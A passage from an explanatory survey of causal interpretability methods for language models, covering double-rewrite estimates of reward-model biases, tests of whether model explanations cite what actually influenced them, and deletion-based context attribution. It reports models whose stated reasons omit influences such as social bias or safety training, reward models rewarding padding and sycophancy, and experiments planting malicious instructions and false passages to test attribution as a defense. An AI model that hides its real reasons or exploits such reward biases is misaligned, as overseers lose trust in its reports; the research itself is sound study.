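$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } W=0 \end{cases}$$

The algorithm estimates the ATT by averaging $\delta$ over the responses that had the attribute, and the ATU by averaging it over those that lacked it. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by group size, gives an estimate of the ATE. The calculation doesn't use the original responses' scores.

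Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for the attribute and 1 point for clean spelling, and the rewriter always fixes typos. Suppose also that the responses with the attribute are misspelt and the others are clean:

| Response | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt, with the attribute | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Clean, without the attribute | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

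The true effect is 2, but the naive estimate is 2 − 1 = 1. With one rewrite, the estimate from the misspelt response is also only 1, because removing the attribute lowers the score by 2 points but fixing the typos raises it by 1. With two rewrites, both texts in the comparison have clean spelling, so the estimate is 2.

Comparing two rewrites can also cancel larger errors. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original response asks the user to clarify what "task rabbit" means. When told to make the tone positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of the service, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Rewriting that version to be negative again kept the explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the positive rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.031, which includes the effect of adding the explanation, while comparing it with the negative rewrite gives 0.014.

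### What the cancellation depends on

Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel under two assumptions. They write a response as $Y(W, Z, \xi)$, where $Z$ stands for properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for those it might change, such as spelling. They assume first that every rewrite draws a new $\xi$ from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute. Second, they assume that the reward is a sum:

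$$R = R_{W,Z}(W, Z) + R_\xi(\xi)$$

For a response that has the attribute, let $\tilde\xi$ come from the first rewrite and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ from the second. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = R_{W,Z}(1, Z) - R_{W,Z}(0, Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\tilde{\tilde\xi})] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\tilde\xi)].$$

The last two terms are equal because both rewrites come from the same distribution, so only the effect of the attribute remains. The rewriter's errors only need to match on average, not every time.

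The first assumption fails if rewriting in one direction has a side effect that rewriting in the other doesn't. In the toy case, suppose rewrites towards the attribute also add length worth 0.5 points. The misspelt response still scores 1 after the first rewrite, but after the second it scores $2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5$. The estimate becomes 2.5, and collecting more responses won't correct it.

This kind of imbalance is likely for concepts such as helpfulness, since it's hard to make an answer more helpful without adding words. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) note that editing a text towards one value may take a small, natural substitution, while another value may require a longer or less fluent rewrite. One of their checks compares the probabilities that the model under study assigns to the different versions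 of each text. If versions with one value are consistently far more probable, that is a warning sign that the rewriter may be producing more natural text for that value, though the value might also just be more common in the training data.

A second problem arises if side effects build up. Suppose every rewrite, in either direction, adds length that raises the score by 0.5 points, so a response rewritten twice gains 1 point. The misspelt response then gives $(2 + 1 + 1) - (1 + 0.5) = 2.5$ and the clean one gives $(2 + 1 + 0.5) - (1 + 1) = 1.5$. Their average is still the correct 2, but only because the two groups are the same size. The ATT and the ATU are both wrong, and a reader might mistake the gap between them for a real difference between the groups.

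The additivity assumption fails if the attribute adds more to the score of some texts than others. Suppose it adds 2 points to a clean response but only 1 to a misspelt one. For the misspelt response, RATE gives an effect of 2 instead of 1 because it measures the effect in the cleaned-up version. Similarly, RATE measures the attribute's effect in GPT-4o's prose, which may differ from its effect in ordinary users' prose.

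Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a correct answer.

### Tests on artificially correlated data

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change whether it did. One misspelt review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6 on a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The first rewrite began "Great to see", had no typos, and scored −5.6. The second restored "It was" but not the typos, and also scored −5.6. The estimated effect of the opening vowel is therefore −2.0 if the original is compared with the first rewrite, and zero if the two rewrites are compared.

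Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In the second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and estimated the effect of length, which should hardly affect the classifier's output. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews to correlate length with sentiment more and more strongly, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect included more of the effect of sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

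The typo test suits the method well because GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it changes the opening. The length test is harder because lengthening and shortening are different tasks. In a third test, Reber and colleagues varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity and measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model. The double-rewrite estimate again stayed nearly constant, but the true effect is unknown. If rewriting for helpfulness always added length, the estimate would include the effect of length at every level of correlation and be just as stable.

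### Whether reward models prefer longer answers

Developers have long worried that reward models favour long answers, because a language model trained on those rewards could learn to be wordy. Reber and colleagues found that the naive estimator gave much larger effects of length than RATE did for the reward models they examined. They suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluations. The company NCSOFT developed one of these models to try to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The RATE estimates suggest that it improved less than the naive estimates imply, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

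Their published samples show how rewriting once can exaggerate the effect of length. One forum answer about video games was short and mostly in lower case. GPT-4o lengthened it but also turned it into polished prose, and its score on a third reward model, ArmoRM, rose from 0.117 to 0.155. Shortening this version lowered the score only to 0.147, because the polish remained. Over the eight randomly chosen answers, the average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but in these eight, most of the apparent benefit of length comes from the rewriting itself.

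*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double-rewrite procedure on four newer reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. These models preferred the more verbose answer in 60.1% of pairs. This can be consistent with RATE's small average effects, because the percentage doesn't measure the size of each difference. For five of the eight forum answers, the longer rewrite also scored higher, even though the average gain was close to zero.

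The two studies also lengthened answers differently. Reber and colleagues asked only for a longer answer. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the rewrite added jogging, a daily duration and cortisol levels to a sentence on the benefits of exercise, and made its wording much heavier with jargon. The added facts might have increased a model's preference for this version, while the jargon might have reduced it.

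A preference for some feature is a bias only if it differs from what people want, so Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and for jargon, the choices differed on more than 50% of pairs. The commercial judges preferred sycophantic answers, which agree excessively with the user, about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about 50% of the time.

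Later work still treats length as a problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 that link reward to length independently of content quality. It warns that correcting for length alone can cause training to reinforce other features instead, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites evidence that two common corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where human annotators favoured the longer answer. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit reward models to depend less on length, confidence and similar attributes. They learn the model's internal representation of each attribute partly from rewrites, and they add a separate term for changes common to all the rewrites so that the method doesn't mistake the rewriter's habits for an attribute. Using the edited models for training and response selection produced less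 padded answers of similar quality. Some reward models therefore do seem to encourage padding, even though naive comparisons exaggerate the effect of length.

### Comparing effects with the model's stated reasons

Rewrites can also test whether a model's explanations mention what influenced it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it picked the woman 74% of the time, citing skills, traits and age. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations for either version mentioned gender.

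To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question for each one, either replacing the concept's value or removing the information. They then sample 50 answers to every version. The effect of a concept $C$ with value $c$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over its $m$ alternative values:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{c'} \text{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

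GPT-4o also reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as a reason. The *faithfulness* of the explanations is the correlation, across concepts, between the effects and these rates.

Fifty answers to each version of a question give a noisy estimate. If a model picks one of two candidates about half the time, the difference in log-odds between two versions has a standard error of about 0.4. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by analysing all the questions together with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. They assume that concepts in the same category, such as the identity of the people described, have effects of similar size across the dataset, although the direction can vary from question to question.

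A simplified version shows what this does. Suppose the true shifts in a category are spread around zero with standard deviation $s$, and we observe a shift $d$ with standard error 0.4. The best estimate of the true shift is then

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 0.4^2} \times d.$$

An observed shift of 0.5 becomes 0.40 in a category where shifts are typically large ($s = 0.8$) and 0.03 in one where they are typically tiny ($s = 0.1$). The model estimates the typical size from the data. This makes better use of a small sample, but it can hide a large effect that occurs in only one question.

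Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions from a social bias benchmark, BBQ. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say who is "generally incompetent", or answer that it is undetermined:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, cited | GPT-4o: effect, cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect, cited |
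|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |

All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the rewrite removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training made the models refuse to answer when a question mentioned a social group, and that their explanations did not reveal this. Rewrites that swapped the men's wealth also showed that GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was rich as when he was poor.

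Over all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide, overlapping uncertainty intervals. The scores don't measure how harmful an explanation's omissions are. Although GPT-3.5 scored highest, its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often left out the influence of safety training.

Faithfulness was lower on 30 medical exam questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In a case about a cheerleader who collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32). Claude never mentioned this in its explanations but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

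These effects come from comparing original questions with single rewrites, so they include the effects of other changes the rewriter tends to make. If those changes added the same amount to every measured effect, the correlation would stay the same. But removing a patient's mental state may take more rewording than removing her age, and the extra rewording could make mental state look more influential than it is. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a model can infer a removed fact from another one in the question, removing either fact alone may have little effect.

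More recent models show similar gaps. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. On questions where the hint had changed the answer, the correlation between effects and stated reasons was 0.27 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.34 for Gemma-4-12B. When they removed from each question everything the model hadn't credited in its explanation and asked again, the correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.92. On BBQ, the model that did the rewriting often mixed up which answer option referred to which person, so Luo and colleagues had to rename the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" to get valid comparisons.

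Arcuschin and colleagues look on a larger scale for influences that a model doesn't mention. Like RATE, their method compares two rewrites of a text and leaves out the original. They report a concept if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one application and as acceptable in the other.

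### Concepts that survive the rewrite

All of these methods assume that the rewriter changes the intended concept. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024) by asking GPT-4 and the smaller Mistral 7B to make 2,000 Amazon reviews completely neutral while keeping all other information. They then trained a simple classifier on the rewritten reviews to guess whether the originals were positive or negative. If the rewriters had removed all sentiment, the classifier would have been right about half the time.

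| Version of the reviews | Accuracy for sentiment | Accuracy for topic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase only | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4, one prompt with examples | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4, two steps | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B, two steps | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| Human editors, two steps | 80.0% | 84.2% |

The best method had GPT-4 list the passages that expressed sentiment, then rewrite the review without them. The classifier still recovered the sentiment three-quarters of the time. Three human editors did no better, though they edited only 152 reviews, so their figures are imprecise.

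Part of the difficulty may be that facts can convey sentiment. "I returned the camera after two days" contains no emotional language, but few people would write it in a positive review. Removing it would also remove information that the model was instructed to keep. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 52.4% by editing the numerical representation of each review instead of its text. But there may be no real text with that representation, so this method doesn't provide an input for a language model.

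The test may exaggerate the problem for effect estimates. The classifier learned from rewritten reviews with known labels, so it could use any statistical trace, including those the rewriter introduced, such as a stock phrase in place of praise. A model without this training might not react to those traces. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues also chose sentiment because it is spread throughout a review. A one-sentence hint, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, is much easier to remove. The rewriters were models from early 2024, so newer ones may do better.

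When a rewrite doesn't fully remove an attribute, the attribute's estimated effect will usually be too small. Rewriting twice doesn't correct this, because the attribute still differs too little between the two rewrites. In the toy example with typos, suppose the first rewrite leaves a quarter of the attribute in place. The first rewrite then scores 1.5 instead of 1, the second still scores 3, and the estimated effect is 1.5 instead of 2.

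## Experiments that delete parts of the context

Deletion experiments test whether a particular passage in the context caused an output. For example, a Reddit joke in the model's context led Google's AI Overviews to suggest adding glue to pizza sauce, according to *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025).

The joke caused the advice but was not good evidence for it. Deletion experiments are a form of *contributive* attribution, the search for passages that led the model to make a statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from *corroborative* attribution, the search for passages that support the statement.

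### Removing one passage at a time

Suppose a model has given a response $R$ to a query $Q$, using a context $C$ made up of passages $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The *leave-one-out effect* of passage $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

After deleting a passage, the experimenter feeds the original response back in and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This avoids sampling noise because the model doesn't generate a new response. If the deletion halves the probability of the response, the effect is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. This method measures the probability of the exact wording, so a deletion that makes the model give the same answer in different words also counts as an effect.

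Cohen-Wang and colleagues study a single sentence of the response by computing its probability given everything the model had already written. Suppose the context says when a man was born, and the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the birth year from the context lowers the probability of the first sentence but may not affect the second, which follows from the first. The calculation holds the first sentence, a mediator, fixed, so it measures only the context's direct effect on the second.

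Deletions can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

Computing every leave-one-out effect takes $n + 1$ runs of the model. ContextCite needs fewer runs because it deletes many sentences at once:

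1. Delete each sentence of the context with probability one half, and repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened contexts.
2. Compute the probability of the original response under each one, and convert it to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
3. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is still there and 0 if not. Fit the log-odds with $b + \sum_i w_i v_i$, choosing the weights to minimize the squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$. This method, called LASSO, sets most of the weights to exactly zero.
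4. Use $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$.

In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. So few are enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$.

Apart from shrinkage caused by the penalty, a sentence's weight estimates the average effect of including it when about half of the other sentences are missing, whereas a leave-one-out score measures its effect when all the others are present. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests on two small models, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction first more than 95% of the time. The 32 runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, but the same runs can be used for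 every sentence in the response.

### Two passages that each state the answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 when its context contains neither of two passages, and with probability 0.9 when it contains either or both. If both are present, deleting one leaves the probability at 0.9, so each passage has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though together they raise the probability by 0.8.

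The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides this total between them. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in $S$. The value of passage $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average gain from adding passage $i$ when the passages are added in random order. In the example, the first passage added contributes 0.8 and the second contributes nothing. Each passage comes first half the time, so its average gain is 0.4.

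Now suppose instead that the model needs both passages. Wang and colleagues use the facts that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie, with the question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller. Say that the probability is 0.9 with both facts and 0.1 otherwise:

| Score of each passage | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gain from the passage alone | 0.8 | 0 |
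| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The leave-one-out effect is the relevant measure for deciding whether to cut one passage from the prompt, while the gain from the passage alone shows whether it could have produced the answer by itself. The Shapley value is for dividing credit among passages, for instance to pay publishers for their contributions to an answer. The passages' Shapley values add up to the total effect of the context, but two passages get the same values whether either one would be enough or both are needed.

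When either of two passages is enough to produce the response, ContextCite without its penalty gives each a weight of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. The fitted model then predicts that the response has a probability of 25% with neither passage, 75% with one and 96% with both. It wrongly implies that deleting one passage matters when the other remains, because a linear model can't represent two passages that substitute for each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest leaving a few deletions out of the fit and checking whether the fitted model predicts their effects.

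More copies make the problem worse. If the context contains five copies of a passage and any one suffices, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.16. In ContextCite's random deletions, a copy matters only when the other four are gone, which happens one time in 16, so its average effect on the probability is 0.05. With 32 deletions, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five copies, in which case the probability never changes and every weight is zero.

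### Shortcuts for long contexts

Computing an exact Shapley value requires running the model on all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ passages. Researchers usually sample random orders instead and add the passages one at a time in each order, but this still takes about $n$ runs per order.

TracLLM finds the $K$ passages that contributed most to the output by scoring groups of passages. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, it starts with 8 groups of 25, computes each group's Shapley value, and keeps the best 5 groups. It then splits each of these in half and repeats the process until every group is a single passage, which takes six rounds of scoring.

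Wang and colleagues also change how the scores are calculated. TracLLM averages only the largest gains, such as the top 20%, because a passage like "Bob is taller than Charlie" adds little when the other fact isn't in the context yet. It can also compute scores by several methods and take the highest. In the example above, averaging only the larger of the two gains gives every passage a score of 0.8 in both columns of the table. These scores are useful for ranking passages that may have caused the output, but they no longer sum to the total effect.

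To test the method, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction five times into long documents, or added five false passages per question to a database from which a system retrieved 50. They then measured what share of the passages each method reported were malicious (its precision), using Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Instructions in documents (MuSiQue): precision, seconds | False passages (NQ): precision, seconds |
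|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22, 2 | 0.74, 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 192 | 0.24, 33 |
| Shapley, random orders | 0.68, 456 | 0.82, 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72, 411 | 0.83, 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94, 4 | 0.87, 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94, 404 | 0.89, 144 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as we would expect with five copies. Testing each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about 1% of the computing time, probably because a single malicious passage was usually enough to mislead the model. In principle, TracLLM has a clearer advantage when several passages work only in combination, but that was rarely the case in these attacks. Wang and colleagues prove that the search with ordinary Shapley values finds all the responsible passages if each of them suffices alone or if all of them are necessary, provided there are no more than $K$. The proof doesn't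 cover mixtures, such as when two facts are necessary and one of them appears twice.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out with three shortcuts. The first reuses the model's computations for the text before each deletion, which made the calculation about 1.6 times faster. The second computes the scores with a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The third deletes whole paragraphs first, then examines individual sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. Combinations of these shortcuts made the calculation up to 300 times faster.

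The paragraph shortcut relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. The paragraph effects and these sums had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, but the approximation fails when text is repeated. If two paragraphs state the answer, each scores about zero and the search may discard both. If it keeps only one, a sentence in that paragraph will look decisive because its duplicate is gone.

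Other methods avoid rerunning the language model on shortened prompts. *TokenShapley* calculates Shapley values for a simpler predictor, which predicts each word of the response from the most similar places in the context. The values are exact for this predictor, but not for the language model. For closed models that return only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on prompts and responses. The paper describes the result as observational attribution, not causal modelling.

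### How many model calls are necessary

AttriBoT's shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate every leave-one-out effect with guaranteed accuracy, if the model meets a certain condition.

They replace deletion with a gradual version. Each token or passage $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is 0 when it is fully present and 1 when it is hidden. The model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, multiply its influence by $1 - w_i$. Let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the fixed response. Near the full context, it has a Taylor series:

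$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i T_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} w_i w_j + \cdots$$

Let $\|T^{(r)}\|$ be the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of degree $r$. The *stability* condition is that

$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1.$$

The theorem requires $\alpha(4)$ to be finite, which means that the bound on the coefficients shrinks by a factor of four with each degree. Interactions among many passages must therefore fade quickly. If they do, the algorithm estimates all $n$ effects to within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$, with any fixed probability of success such as 99%, using a number of calls of order

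$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Beyond a certain length, a longer context doesn't require more calls. If the constant hidden in this formula were 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would take about 215 calls whether the context had a thousand tokens or a million.

The algorithm gets all the linear terms $T_i$ from one ordinary gradient. The second-order part of passage $i$'s effect is $T_{ii}$, a diagonal entry of a large matrix $T$. A call with a random vector $g$ returns $Tg$. Multiplying the $i$-th entry of $Tg$ by the complex conjugate of $g_i$ gives $T_{ii}$ plus terms that average to zero over many random vectors. The algorithm estimates higher-degree terms similarly. It discards the most extreme estimates, averages the rest, and runs an exact deletion for the passages whose estimates look least reliable.

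Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if each call returns the same kinds of information: the value of $\phi$, its gradient, and the gradient's derivatives in a chosen direction. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms. The leave-one-out effects of these functions are the diagonal of a matrix, and each call returns only two products of that matrix with a vector. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it involves derivatives, and it requires access to the model's internals.

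Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and asked what colour the coating turns. The gradient singled out this item, so they computed its effect exactly and used the algorithm only for the other eleven. In 128 trials with eight random vectors each, the estimates varied less than those of an earlier type of sketch. The estimated size of the Taylor coefficients also decreased across the four degrees they measured.

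This only weakly supports the stability condition. The eleven items were irrelevant to the question, so the decay was measured where there was little effect, and results for four degrees can't establish a bound for every degree. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that deleting each of the twelve items may be faster. A hidden passage still takes up space in the prompt, so hiding it might not have the same effect as deleting it.

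### Checking the scores with more deletions

Researchers usually evaluate attribution scores with two metrics that Cohen-Wang and colleagues define. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the decrease in the log-probability of the original response when the $k$ highest-scoring passages are deleted. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the effects of new random deletions. For each deletion, the evaluator adds up the scores of the remaining passages. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the original response after each deletion.

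Both checks define importance the same way as the methods they evaluate. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on the top-1 drop, because those scores rank passages by that drop. ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because it fits its weights to the same kind of random deletions that the LDS uses. In tests with LLaMA 3 8B on a question-answering dataset, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports an LDS of 0.97 for ContextCite, 0.88 for AttriBoT, 0.64 for TracLLM and 0.39 for TokenShapley.

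That makes ContextCite a good choice for predicting the effects of further deletions, but neither check can reveal a problem with deletion itself. In the example where either passage is enough, the top-1 drop is zero whichever passage a method picks, so a perfect method and a random one would score the same.

### Knowledge held in the weights

A model may also have learned the answer during training. In the two-passage example, the probability of the right answer would then be 0.9 even with neither passage, so all the scores, including the Shapley values, would be zero. Changing the prompt cannot remove information stored in the model's weights.

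*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests the effect of a model's prior knowledge by deliberately adding it through fine-tuning. The researchers built the WMDP-Cyber++ dataset from 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with six relevant passages, three from a collection used for fine-tuning and three from a collection left out of it. GPT-4o combined the passages into one readable document, and the researchers tracked the source of each part. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the models did learn the material.

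The researchers used four new measures:

- **Base-model context attribution score (BCS)** tests the top passages on the model before fine-tuning. One part is the share of the accuracy gained from the full context that the top $k$ passages recover on their own. The other is the share that disappears without them. BCS is the square root of their product.
- **Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC)** compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, with most of the weight on the top few.
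- **Attribution preservation score (APS)** is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC.
- **Source separation precision (SSP)** is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as known from training or new. The researchers added a rule that turns each method's scores into labels, roughly by treating a low score as a sign that the model already knew the content.

TracLLM had the best BCS in seven of nine comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered all of the gain from the context, but removing them lost only 44% of that gain, which gives a BCS of $\sqrt{1.00 \times 0.44} = 0.66$. The other three passages could apparently make up for much of the loss.

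CAC was between 0.34 and 0.56 across all methods and models. It compares two rankings' top passage, then their top two, top three and so on, giving each comparison half the weight of the one before. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so TracLLM's scores of 0.34 to 0.37 are barely above chance.

Deleting a passage matters less once the model has learned its content, so even an exact measurement of the causal effect would change after fine-tuning. The researchers treat a low CAC as a fault because the passage still supports the answer after fine-tuning. Their result shows that these scores are a poor guide to which passages support an answer, but not that they misjudge the effects of deletion. Some of the reshuffling may also be noise. If several of the six passages contain the same information, their scores are all close to zero and small disturbances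 can reorder them. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change without relevant new knowledge.

For every method, SSP was close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, and the best result was 0.52. Other cutoffs for turning scores into labels wouldn't have helped. SSP uses only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without any context, so deleting a new passage from the six may have as little effect as deleting a familiar one. This would help explain the near-random results.

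A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model had already learned its content. Two more runs help to tell these apart. If the response is already likely with no context, the model probably didn't need the passage. If the response is unlikely without context but likely with this passage alone, something else in the context probably duplicates the passage.

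The difference matters when software discards low-scoring passages. In the researchers' example, documentation says that the command `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A model that knows this may answer correctly without the documentation, but a user who wants to verify the answer still needs it.

### Searching for a deletion that changes the output

All the scores so far concern one fixed response. A company may also want to know why a prompt tends to produce toxic or politically slanted text, whatever the exact words. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) studies this by generating new outputs. A classifier rates each output for the chosen property, and the researchers combine the ratings into one score, such as the average sentiment or the share of toxic outputs. A *prompt-counterfactual explanation*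 is a minimal set of words or sentences whose removal moves this score past a chosen threshold. Minimal means that removing only part of the set would not be enough.

Their algorithm replaces each element of the prompt with underscores in turn, generates several outputs and records the score. Any single element whose replacement moves the score past the threshold is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining elements, starting with the smallest combinations, until it has found enough explanations or run out of time.

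Goethals and colleagues asked GPT-2 100 times to "create a horrible short story about a dog", and the stories had a negative average sentiment. Without the word "horrible", the average was positive, so "horrible" is an explanation for the negative average. Many of the stories from the prompt without it were still negative, though. If the goal had been to make very negative stories rare, the same search might have returned a different explanation or none.

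In their main experiments, Goethals and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B and asked for up to five explanations per prompt. Explanations averaged between 1.04 and 1.15 words for political slant and toxicity. For sentiment, where the units were whole sentences, they averaged about 2.2 sentences.

An average effect measures how much the output changes when the experimenter makes a chosen change to the input. This method instead searches for an input change that produces a specified result, and returns that change. In the earlier example, if the threshold is a 0.5 probability of the answer and either passage is enough to stay above it, the only explanation is the pair, because both passages must be deleted to cross the threshold. If both passages are needed, deleting either one crosses it, so each is an explanation by itself. The method thus separates two cases that have identical Shapley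 values. But like the flip rate, it counts a tiny change in probability that crosses the threshold and ignores a large one that doesn't.

Searching through many candidates also produces false positives. Goethals and colleagues generated only ten outputs per candidate, except for toxicity. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and the threshold is 50%. Hiding a word that has no effect will still give fewer than five right-leaning articles out of ten about 17% of the time. If none of the words matters, the search still has an 84% chance of finding at least one single-word explanation. For a headline that leads to right-leaning articles 80% of the time, that chance is only about 6%. Testing each explanation again on new outputs would expose most of these errors.

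## Experiments on retrieved documents in question answering and search agents

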